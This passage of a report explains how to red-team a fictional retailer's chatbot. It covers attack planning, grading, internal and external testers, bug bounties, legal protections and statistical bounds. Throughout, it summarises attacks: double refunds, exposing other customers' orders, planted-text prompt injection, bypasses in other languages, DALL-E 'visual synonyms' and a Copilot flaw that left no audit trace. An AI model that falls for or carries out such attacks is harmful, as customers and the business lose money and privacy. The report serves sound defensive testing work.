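
### The plan for 900 attempts

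The retailer plans 30 attack ideas with 30 variants each. An idea is a way of reaching a forbidden outcome, such as claiming twice for one item. A variant keeps the idea but changes the wording, the language, the customer's story or the length of the conversation. Each attempt is one whole conversation, or one burst of requests if the idea is to run up the computing bill. Internal testers take 10 ideas and make 300 attempts, and external testers take the other 20 and make 600.

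| Forbidden outcome | Internal testers' ideas | External testers' ideas | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot pays a refund that it should not | 3 | 6 | 270 |
| The chatbot reveals an order to the wrong person | 2 | 7 | 270 |
| The chatbot emails a stranger's message to a customer | 1 | 4 | 150 |
| The chatbot gives a wrong answer that costs a customer money | 4 | 0 | 120 |
| One user runs up a large computing bill | 0 | 3 | 90 |
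| Total | 10 | 20 | 900 |

The internal testers take all the ideas for getting the chatbot to give wrong answers because they know the returns policy. Eighteen of the 30 ideas target refunds and order details because a thief would want those most.

Thirty variants is a reasonable minimum for one idea. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic in a benchmark, though it says no number is magic. Some variants should be long conversations, since OWASP AI Exchange warns that an attack that fails in the first message may succeed by the tenth. Others should be in languages besides English. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that when testers asked the simple question "Do you know any special words?" in certain languages, the AI did not recognise that "special words" meant the same as "secret phrase". IMDA suggests that a lack of training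 data may be the reason, and that this could make guardrails easier to bypass.

Before attacking, the testers check that the chatbot works normally, for example that a customer with a broken kettle gets her refund. OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that each control works under normal conditions, because otherwise testers can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

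Because the chatbot's replies vary, the testers would ideally run every variant several times. IMDA also accepts running the full set once and repeating a smaller selection, such as the borderline cases. The retailer does this and reports the repeats separately from the 900 attempts.

### Grading, fixing and retesting

The testers decide what will count as success before they send an attack. For forbidden outcome 2, the retailer gives an invented customer a street name that appears nowhere else in its records, and a program searches every reply and outgoing email for that name. For refunds, the grader reads the payment log, because the chatbot might announce a refund that the service never paid, or apologise for being unable to help after the service has paid one.

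Suppose one of the internal testers' ideas works. The finding might stand in the report like this:

| Finding 4 | The chatbot refunds the same item twice |
|---|---|
| What happened | A customer received 50 pounds for a broken kettle, started a new conversation and received another 50 pounds for the same kettle |
| How often | 11 of 30 variants: 10 of 28 on the copy and 1 of 2 on the live chatbot |
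| Severity | Serious, because an attacker takes money and can repeat the attack on other orders |
| Cause | The refund service checks the amount but not whether it has already paid for the item |
| Fix | The refund service keeps a record of each refunded item and rejects a second claim |
| Responsible | Payments team, by 14 March |
| Retest | The same 30 variants, 30 new ones, and an honest customer with two broken kettles |

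OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting how often an attack works because a single pass or fail hides the variation between tries. At 11 successes in 30, a thief would need about three tries per payment. The finding would still matter at a lower rate, because a thief can automate the tries, and OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a rare outcome if its impact is high. The retailer ranks its findings by the severity scale, so this one goes above findings about rude limericks, however many there are.

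The report also lists what nobody tested. OWASP AI Exchange treats a gap in coverage as a finding in its own right. If the chatbot also runs in the retailer's phone app and the testers used only the website, the report should list the app as untested.

The fix for the double refund belongs in the refund service, not in the system prompt, for the same reason as the 50-pound cap. The retest includes new variants because a fix can block the exact messages in the report but miss other versions of the same attack. It also includes the customer with two broken kettles, to see whether the new check refuses a legitimate second refund.

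Once the fix works, the retailer adds the 30 variants to a set of tests that runs automatically before each software release. NeuralTrust describes a similar step in the OWASP manual, and IMDA's *Moonshot CICD* is a tool for running such tests. The saved tests will catch the double refund if a later change brings it back. They can't find new kinds of attack, so people still have to think of those.

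### When to test again

A chatbot's behaviour can change even when nobody at the retailer has touched the code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) attributes such changes to suppliers releasing new model versions and to companies editing prompts, adjusting the document search or updating the documents. Giving the chatbot a new tool is a bigger change, because it gives an attacker another target.

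| Change | What could go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may fall for attacks that the old one resisted | All the saved tests and the 900-attempt plan |
| Edited instructions | A new sentence may weaken an old rule | All the saved tests, and every idea that involves the edited rule |
| New documents | A page may contain planted text or contradict the shop's policy | The ideas that use documents, and ordinary questions about the new pages |
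| New tool | An attacker may be able to take something new | All the saved tests, after a new threat model and new attack ideas |

A retailer that edits its help pages every week can't make 900 attempts each time. It can run the saved tests automatically after every edit and keep the full exercise for a new model or a major new tool. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed model version, the retailer can choose when to switch to a new model and test it first.

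Attackers' methods change even when the chatbot doesn't. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running the tests regularly and reviewing the choice of attacks each time. It also advises keeping a record of the attacks that testers left out because the company would accept the risk. For example, a trick that could once only make the chatbot write limericks will need testing if the chatbot can now change a delivery address.

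## What do internal testers find, and what do they miss?

Internal testers make 300 of the 900 attempts on the fictional retailer's chatbot, and one of them thought of claiming two refunds for the same kettle. Suppose she used to work in customer service and remembered a week when some people were refunded twice through the shop's old form. An outsider could also have thought of such a simple fraud, but the internal tester had a reason to try it on the first morning.

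### What employees know and can reach

Knowing the company's policies helps most when a failure looks like normal service, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares. Anyone who handles the retailer's returns would notice at once if the chatbot gave a customer 28 days to return a sale item instead of 14.

Employees can also use internal logs to find out what a chatbot did. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that outside researchers discovered in Copilot, the company's AI assistant. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the central record of user and administrator activity. Other logs did capture the activity, but only Microsoft's staff could check them to see whether anybody had used the flaw. They analysed more than 90 million of these logs, found no evidence that the flaw had harmed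 a customer, and repaired the central record.

Internal testers also have more time than a hired firm, whose contract usually has an end date. They can raise an objection while the refund tool is still being designed, when changing it takes an afternoon. After the launch, they can test again every time somebody edits the instructions.

Some facts are also easier to share with a colleague. If the retailer's fraud alarm goes off at the tenth refund in a day, an internal tester who knows this can test what happens at nine. The retailer might hesitate to give that number to a new outside firm, and it should probably also limit which employees know it.

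Finally, an employee can take a fault straight to the person who can fix it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it. One was an engineer who also tests her company's virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes. Her team divides up the simulated attacks each day, then works out where each problem is and how to repair it. An external tester may have to report the fault in writing and hope the right person reads it.

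### A large internal team at work

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Of those products, 45 percent were apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters were therefore software built around a model, like the retailer's chatbot.

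Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible harm and work backwards to the attack, as the retailer does. They also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model. This helps a retailer that rents its model and can't look inside it. Its testers do need a good understanding of the whole system. In one Microsoft operation, testers obtained private user data by combining steps that would have been less serious alone. They used hand-written prompts to learn which internal functions an application had, then planted text that got it to write a script calling those functions.

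In another of the team's cases, an application that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated component for handling the files. The attack didn't involve prompts. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service contact Microsoft's internal systems, and perhaps gained unauthorized privileges. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The red team had begun by scanning the application's services, as an outsider might, but an employee could also look for such faults by reading a list of the installed software.

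The authors all work for Microsoft, so this is a company's description of its own testing. They present five case studies from more than 80 operations, but don't count the faults found, the faults repaired or the faults that someone else discovered later. The paper is good evidence of what an internal team can find, but not of how much it misses.

The newer figures show that even a large red team can test only a small share of a company's products. Microsoft reports more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before, which fits the figure of 67 for 2024 reported by the technology news site DIGIT. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. If each operation covers about 1.25 products, as in the earlier paper, 100 operations cover 125, or one in twenty of the number reviewed.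 This comparison is rough because the periods overlap only partly. Microsoft saves the red team for new technologies and high-impact risks, and product teams also assess their own work.

### Independence inside an organisation

A developer who assumes that customers claim only one refund per item will build the refund service on that assumption and will probably base his tests on it. Even if he is honest, he may never try a second claim. A colleague from another team doesn't share his assumption, and she doesn't have to answer to her manager if the launch is late.

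Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but it leaves the fixes to teams that also have other work.

The separation isn't always complete. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers. The red team helped identify its main risks, including jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, but the team developing Cowork ran the custom evaluations of how well it resisted them. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say what it was compared with, so readers can't judge how good the evaluations were.

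Some of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked a system and proposed the repairs. A small company may have to work this way. If the retailer has six programmers, it can't spare three for a separate red team, but the people who built the document search can attack the refund tool, and vice versa. Someone outside the project can also choose what to test and grade the results. If the project team wants to launch with a serious finding unresolved, the retailer could require the finance director's signature.

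The model supplier has internal testers as well, but they work on a different problem.

| Testers | What they know best | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own developers | The instructions, the tools and the code they wrote | Faults that follow from their own assumptions |
| A separate team at the retailer | The shop's policies, logs and past faults | Weaknesses deep in the model, and anything their managers rule out of scope |
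| The model supplier's team | The model and how it was trained | Faults in the retailer's refund service, help pages and identity check |

Microsoft both supplies AI and uses other companies' AI, and it now has separate rules for the two roles. The latest version of its internal standard is the first to include a chapter on deploying AI, which covers applications made by other companies as well. A retailer with no red team of its own has at least as much reason to treat its part of the work as a separate job.

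### Launch dates, narrow tasks and old habits

Organisations often bring in internal testers too late to make full use of their advantages. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release. By then, fixing a problem with the basic design requires expensive rework. The engineer with the try-on app said that early results didn't meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides.

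Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the problem of pressure, since the bluntest accounts of it come from two outsourced testers. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to save trouble later. The other tester's team found a way to pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system, and furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

Testers often have too little standing to challenge a design they think is wrong. One interviewee's red team consisted of four part-time interns. On another project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

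A finding can be put off even when nobody is trying to suppress it. Suppose a tester discovers the double refund two weeks before the retailer's Christmas launch, and the repair takes three weeks. Everyone can see what a delay would cost, but the loss to thieves is a guess, so the retailer may leave the repair until January. It could instead launch on time with the refund tool switched off, but somebody has to suggest this, and the tester may not be at the meeting.

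Managers can also make the task so narrow that it reveals very little. One tester worked on a social media company's AI system that writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues divided up a list of keywords to monitor, and their discussions did not go beyond it. This kind of test catches banned words but would miss a cruel comment that uses only permitted ones. A tester at an online shopping company explained such minimal efforts by saying that regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it was content to be the second least compliant in its industry. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy".

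Familiarity with a model can narrow the attacks that internal testers think of. A university researcher told the interviewers that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests them, and so run into the defences the developers prepared. This is plausible, but he was describing internal testers from outside. An external expert who tested a government chatbot had nearly the opposite experience. His manager told the testers to use their imagination and skip any attack documented online, assuming the engineers would already have fixed it. Testers can check that assumption in a few minutes by trying a published attack, and criminals can find the same attacks online.

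The interviews show how such pressures work in practice, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited the 17 participants through social networks and personal referrals in one country. Only nine were testers, engineers or managers working on their own organisation's systems, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Many of the most striking remarks were each made by only one person.

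### Specialists and a wider pool

Some failures are hard to recognise without special training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable at judging replies about medicine or cybersecurity, so they brought in experts. To test how chatbots respond to people in distress, team members played users who were grieving or spoke of harming themselves. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine, because a reply that seems kind to a programmer may be the wrong thing to say.

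Expertise in a subject doesn't always carry over to chatbots. An engineer working on an AI therapy app told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had supplied sound questionnaires, but the developers had to shorten them because users grew impatient when an AI system gave them the full versions. Microsoft accepts in a July 2026 post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate".

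A company may already employ some of the people its red team lacks. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes a bug bounty that the business software company Salesforce ran for its own staff. Employees attacked an AI tool that helps programmers write code, and the highest-scoring report of a fault won a cash prize. Some found that the tool might use a customer's gender when it wrote code to predict purchases. The winner was an engineer who already worked on product vulnerabilities, so opening the contest to other staff didn't produce an unexpected winner.

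The company's Responsible AI team then wrote more prompts by hand for risks the employees had not covered well, and added guardrails. Cha and colleagues say this cut problematic outputs from hostile prompts by 90 percent. They don't give the number of prompts or say whether the final test used new ones. If the team measured the improvement with the same prompts it had used to design the guardrails, the figure is probably too high.

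The tool's users are also less likely to be hostile than those of a shop's chatbot, which anyone with a browser can use. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* explains that most of the company's users are legitimate customers who have logged in, so much of its testing looks for harm that well-meaning people cause by accident.

The retailer could still run a staff bounty like Salesforce's. Its returns clerks have seen customers send back boxes of bricks, and they may know more about refund fraud than its programmers do. The retailer would need to choose its scoring rules carefully. Salesforce's rules gave priority to bias, safety and privacy, and a retailer that copied them might receive many reports about tone and none about theft. A bounty also leaves no record of failed attacks, because people report only their successes. If no reports arrive, the chatbot may have resisted every attack, or the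 staff may have been too busy to test it.

### Would outsiders have found more?

A fair comparison would have internal and external testers attack the same chatbot under the same conditions. Salesforce came close when it hired an outside firm to attack the programming tool its employees had tested. Sarah Tan, who co-wrote the paper, says that each kind of testing uncovers blind spots in the other. That may well be true, but Cha and colleagues don't list what each group found, so nobody outside the company can check. Microsoft, which used ten outside firms with general red-teaming expertise over the past year, doesn't publish a comparison either. The Copilot flaw shows that outsiders sometimes find what a large internal team has missed, but one case can't show how often this happens.

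The retailer's 900 attempts won't provide a fair comparison of internal and external testers, because the two groups have different tasks. If the external testers open more orders, the reason may be that they have seven ideas for opening them and the internal testers have two. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same copy of the chatbot, documents, number of days and judge, and neither should see the other's results.

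The overlap between the internal and external testers' findings is as interesting as the totals, because it can be used to estimate how many faults both groups missed. Suppose the internal testers find eight serious faults and the external testers find six, with four on both lists. The internal testers have then found two-thirds of the external testers' faults. If those six are typical of all the serious faults, the internal testers' eight are also about two-thirds of the total, which would be 12. The two groups have found ten different faults, so they have missed about two. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. For chatbots the estimate will usually be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

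## What do external testers add, and on what terms?

External testers make 600 of the 900 attempts on the fictional retailer's chatbot. Some of them know attacks, languages or subjects that nobody at the retailer knows. They also work under very different terms, which affect what they look for and whether the retailer hears about the attacks that failed.

The terms below are typical, though contracts and bounty rules vary.

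| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who chooses the scope | Who may publish | Resulting incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testing firm | The client, for the work | Whatever the contract allows, often a staging copy and some documents | The client, with the firm's advice | Usually the client | To win the next contract |
| Invited subject expert | The organisation, through a fee or grant, or nobody | Often a version that is not yet public | The organisation at first, then partly the expert | The organisation, or both if they agree | To learn something and be invited again |
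| Bug bounty | The organisation, for accepted reports only | Usually the same as any customer's | The organisation, in its published rules | The finder, usually once the organisation agrees | To find something that pays, quickly |
| Uninvited researcher | Nobody, or the researcher's own employer | The same as any customer's | The researcher | The researcher, at some legal risk | To find something worth publishing |

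### Hired testing firms

A firm that attacks chatbots for a living has probably seen the retailer's mistakes at other companies. It also has tools and staff ready, so the retailer doesn't need to build a red team for a three-week exercise.

The client pays the testing firm and decides whether to hire it again, so a firm that wants more work has a reason not to embarrass the manager who hired it. It also has a reason to report something, because a report with no findings looks like poor value. The firm can easily avoid both problems by writing a long report of trivial findings, none of which would delay the launch.

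The retailer can write the contract to weaken these incentives. It can pay the same fee whatever the firm finds, send the report to the finance director as well as the project manager, and have someone else retest the fixes. It should also ask for a record of all 600 attempts, including the failures. Without that record, it can't tell 20 different ideas from one weak idea that the firm reworded 600 times. If the retailer wants to advertise that outsiders have tested its chatbot, the contract can also require it to publish the scope and dates of the tests.

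Buyers also find it hard to judge whether a testing firm is any good. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that the cybersecurity non-profit CREST has opened an accreditation for firms that test language-model systems, and that buyers previously had no independent way to check whether a tester understood the technology. Singapore announced a similar scheme on 18 May 2026, which EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes as reportedly the first in Asia. Accreditation should help buyers avoid firms that have only ever tested websites, but it doesn't change who pays the firm or who decides what gets tested.

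### Invited experts

Some organisations also invite individual experts, whose field may be unrelated to security. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outsiders.

External testers can discover risks that nobody has listed. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. External testers can also find ways around existing safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexual pictures by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Outside experts also contribute specialist knowledge. For example, scientists assessed how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. Independent testers make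 the results more trustworthy because they reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest.

Independence is the weakest of these arguments, because OpenAI chooses the experts, decides which version they see, writes their instructions and judges whether a finding breaks its policies. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. An expert who values that advantage has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

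They also compare four versions of a system that a company could give its testers:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safety measures | What the model is capable of before anyone restrains it | It is hard to use and unlike what customers will get |
| Unreleased model with some safety measures | Whether the model's own refusals work | It does not show how safe the finished product will be |
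| Unreleased model with safety measures in the model and the surrounding system | Whether some of the surrounding safeguards work | It may lack the systems that detect and respond to misuse |
| Released product | How everything works together, including the tools | Users already have access when the findings arrive |

The paper dates from November 2024 and is mainly about models, so only part of it carries over to a business chatbot. The retailer rents its model and will never see the versions in the first two rows. Its staging copy corresponds to the third row and its live chatbot to the fourth. How much the testers know about the system is a separate choice that the table doesn't cover.

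OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. That was a good reason to use people, but automated testing has since improved, and the finding is probably less true of today's models. Expertise remains a stronger reason to use people, as Microsoft's work with psychologists on users in distress suggests.

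The expertise companies most often lack is language. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) includes an example in which a manufacturer's staff chatbot refuses to discuss sales commissions, then gives the rates when prompted in Mandarin, along with a request to keep them from clients. An English-speaking red team could have tested the chatbot for a week and seen only refusals.

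In July 2026 Microsoft made its use of outside experts more formal by announcing its External Red Team Alliance. Under the alliance, the company has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security, and it is building a network of specialists who will join its red team's work on particular attacks, languages and regions. The labs are free to choose their own questions, which is good for their independence but means that none of them has to test a Microsoft product. Only the network of specialists resembles the external testing a retailer might buy, and the announcement includes no findings from it.

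### Bug bounties

A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine fault, can attract far more people than a company could hire. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers in 64 countries for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about 7,900 dollars per report. Those figures cover Microsoft's bounty programmes in general, not just those for chatbots. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports more than 50,000 dollars in bounties from a few weekends of work on such agents.

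Neither figure counts the people who looked and found nothing, because bounty hunters, like the staff in Salesforce's contest, report only their successes.

Suppose the retailer offers 500 pounds for any serious fault and receives no reports for three months. The chatbot may be sound, or the reward may be too small to attract capable testers. A capable tester who expects to search for 16 hours, with a one in ten chance of finding a fault, can expect to earn 50 pounds, or about 3 pounds an hour. She will probably test a bank's system instead. If the reward were 5,000 pounds, she could expect about 31 pounds an hour. A lack of reports would then be stronger evidence that the chatbot is sound, but still weak unless the retailer knows who took part.

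The retailer can find out what bounty hunters tried by requiring them to register the accounts they use. The logs might then show that 40 people held 700 conversations, of which 650 were attempts to get the chatbot to swear and none involved the refund tool. In that case, the retailer would have a fairly thorough test of its language filter but no evidence about refunds. It has to count attempts separately for each forbidden outcome, because hunters choose their own targets and tend to start with the easy ones.

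As in a staff bounty, the rules influence what people look for, so the retailer could pay nothing for trivial findings and a lot for a way to open a stranger's order. It also has to pay somebody to read the reports. eSecurity Planet says artificial intelligence caused a sharp rise in the number of reports Microsoft received in the second half of the year, and a company with six programmers could easily receive more than it can check.

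A bounty is most useful after a hired firm has finished testing and the retailer has fixed the obvious faults. Otherwise, the retailer could have to pay many people for reporting the same fault.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some people test chatbots without asking the company. They may be academics, security professionals working in their spare time, or customers who noticed something odd. They choose their own scope and have no contract to protect, so they are the most likely to publish findings the company would rather keep quiet. They also face the most legal risk.

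Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which bans unauthorised access, has no defence for people acting in good faith. It is debatable whether typing an odd request into a public chat window counts as unauthorised access, but opening a stranger's order to demonstrate a flaw is much riskier. In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however. The policy is also about security flaws, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who shows that a chatbot gives cruel answers.

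Researchers can also lose their accounts. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect good-faith researchers from account suspensions as well as legal action. They were concerned that some companies' terms of use forbid behaviour that safety tests require, which deters careful researchers but not malicious users.

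The retailer can deal with much of this on one web page. There it would list the tests it permits, tell researchers to use only their own accounts and orders, give an address for reports and promise a reply within, say, ten days. Permission protects a researcher in Britain better than a promise not to sue, because the offence depends on the access being unauthorised. The retailer should also say that its permission doesn't cover the terms of the model supplier or cloud host.

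Without such a page, a customer who discovers the double refund can report it to a company that might call the police, post about it online, or keep quiet. Some will instead use it to claim another 50 pounds.

### What Singapore's pilot found

Hired firms rarely publish their work, so an unusual experiment in Singapore provides useful evidence. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with outside testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, about half of them from Singapore and the rest from eight other places.

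The applications came from ten industries. They included a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, a bank's email generator, a coding assistant and several chatbots. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. Sixteen were live, though seven of these were in beta or open only to a limited group.

Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate answers ranked first, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content, with security and data disclosure far behind. That order makes sense for software that mostly summarises documents for staff, but it makes the pilot overall better evidence about quality testing than about testing for security or data disclosure.

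Most firms built test questions for the particular application, and many added red-teaming or simulated conversations with unusual users. They seldom used ready-made benchmarks except to check for unsafe content. A typical test had a few hundred cases and took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding suitable test data.

Confidentiality and security rules also limited what some testers could see of the data, the system prompts and even the application. Access helped the testers who had it. The firm Advai could refine its attacks on a scam-checking service, in which several steps pass work to one another, because it knew what happened at each step. This supports the retailer's decision to give its external testers the system prompt and the list of tools.

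In one of these tests, the firm AIDX tested Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot that the Malaysian software company Fourtitude built for utilities and government agencies to answer questions about things like opening hours and bills. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude worried that a model trained overseas might not know Malaysian laws and customs on race and religion. It gave AIDX 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics. AIDX applied ten attack methods to each prompt, which made 680 adversarial cases, and a program scored the replies.

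AIDX ran the same cases on the bare language model and found that the chatbot was safer. This comparison is sensible because it shows that the added guardrails and instructions helped. Readers can't tell how much they helped, because the figures in the published chart are disguised. The testers found an attack success rate hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

The result also depends on where the prompts came from. Fourtitude knew which subjects cause offence in Malaysia, and its prompts saved AIDX time and made the test more relevant. But all 680 cases were based on Fourtitude's own list, so the test was likely to miss any topic the company had overlooked. Experts reviewed only the high-risk replies to which the program had given poor scores, so they would have missed any offensive reply that it scored as safe. AIDX was also due to delete the test data at the end, which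 protects confidentiality but prevents anyone from checking the grading later.

Prism Eval ran a much larger test on a staging copy of AskMax, the Changi Airport chatbot. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports about 27,000 adversarial prompts, thirty times the retailer's 900 attempts. Prism Eval measured the average number of steps it took to get an unwanted reply, but the case study doesn't give the number. There is no accepted standard for how many steps would make a public chatbot robust enough, so the airport interpreted the result by its own expectations. Using an external tester still left the airport with substantial work. Its staff spent about 50 hours on the exercise, the same as the testers, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems.

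The organisers wanted to learn how firms test, so they did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also means the pilot can't show how often external testers found serious faults, or whether they found more than the deployers' own staff had.

A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and the two sides agree their own terms and produce a case study for publication within three months. By May 2026, 30 applications from 14 sectors had gone through testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That count starts in February 2025, so it seems to include the pilot's 17 applications.

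The later cases reveal little more about results. In one, AIDX spent about 20 days testing MangaChat, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and teenagers, without access to its internal workings. The AI Verify Foundation case study explains in detail how AIDX scored the replies, including a five-point scale for unsafe content and human review of every automated result. It gives no scores, so a parent could learn from it that the company took testing seriously but not how well the chatbot performed.

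### When the law requires outsiders

Most companies can choose their own mix of internal and external testers, but some European financial firms can't. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain firms to carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Supervisors select the firms, largely by their importance to the financial system and their exposure to technological risk, and can change the interval.

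In a threat-led test, specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks. Most of the firm's staff, including the people who defend its systems, don't know about the test, so it also shows whether anyone notices the attacks.

Articles 26 and 27 determine who may do the testing. Large banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves and has checked that the firm has enough resources and no conflict of interest. An outside provider must still study the likely attackers, and the firm must use external testers for every third test. A firm that tests once every three years could therefore use external testers only once in nine years.

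External testers must also have proven expertise, hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance that covers their own negligence. After the test, the firm gives the supervisor a summary of the findings and its plans for repairs. The supervisor certifies that the test followed the rules, but this does not guarantee that the firm is secure.

DORA has no special rule for chatbots. Its threat-led tests cover a firm's critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. A bank chatbot that only gives branch opening hours would probably not count. One that can make payments might, and the bank and its supervisor would have to decide whether to include it. Even if they included it, the testers could enter the bank's systems through a fraudulent email to an employee and never send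 the chatbot a message. A bank can therefore complete the test without learning whether its chatbot resists prompt injection.

The retailer isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't apply to it. It could still copy the arrangement in which employees do most of the testing, outsiders take over at fixed intervals, and someone outside the project team checks for conflicts of interest. An interval of nine years would be far too long for a chatbot whose model may change twice in one year.

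### Choosing a tester

The retailer's choice depends on what it wants to know.

| Question | Most suitable tester | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot give correct answers about returns? | Internal tester | The current policy and time to read the answers properly |
| Can a stranger open a customer's order or get a refund? | Hired firm, alongside internal testers | The system prompt, the list of tools and the logs |
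| Would the retailer notice an attack in progress? | Hired firm | Permission to test the live chatbot without warning the fraud team |
| Could a reply harm a customer in distress? | Invited psychologist or doctor | Whole conversations to judge, not single replies |
| Do the rules hold in Polish or Urdu? | Invited native speaker | Freedom to write new prompts instead of translating English ones |
| Is there a fault that everyone has overlooked? | Bounty hunters, once the planned tests are over | A reward worth a weekend, and accounts the retailer can count |
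| Are the retailer's public claims about its chatbot true? | Researcher whom the retailer does not pay | Written permission to test, and freedom to publish |
| Does last month's repair still work? | Internal tester | The saved tests and some new variants |

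## How much does a run of failed attacks prove?

Suppose the fictional retailer repairs every fault from its first exercise, including the double refund, and repeats the plan with newly written variants. This time all 900 attempts fail. This result is encouraging, but a chatbot with a rare fault would often produce it too.

The arithmetic is easiest if the attempts are independent and a fair sample of the attacks the retailer worries about, and if the judge graded every one correctly. A poor choice of attacks or a careless judge can make a clean result worthless, however many attempts there were. Independence affects how many attempts count as separate evidence, which makes a large difference to a plan with only 30 ideas.

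### The highest success rate that fits

Let p be the true success rate, the share of all such attempts that would succeed. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and 900 in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^900. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

> (1 − p)^900 = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) = 0.0033

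The bound is therefore about 0.33 percent, or one success in 300 attempts.

When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, and e^(−np) equals 0.05 when np is 2.996. For 900 attempts, this approximation gives 0.333 percent and the exact formula gives 0.332 percent.

Doctors know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), surgeons in Cologne applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some of the series were small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators rely on the same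 rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

The 95 percent means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5 percent of tests. It does not mean that this chatbot's rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.33 percent. That probability would depend on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand. The exact formula works for any confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out, so a more cautious retailer can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to 0.51 percent.

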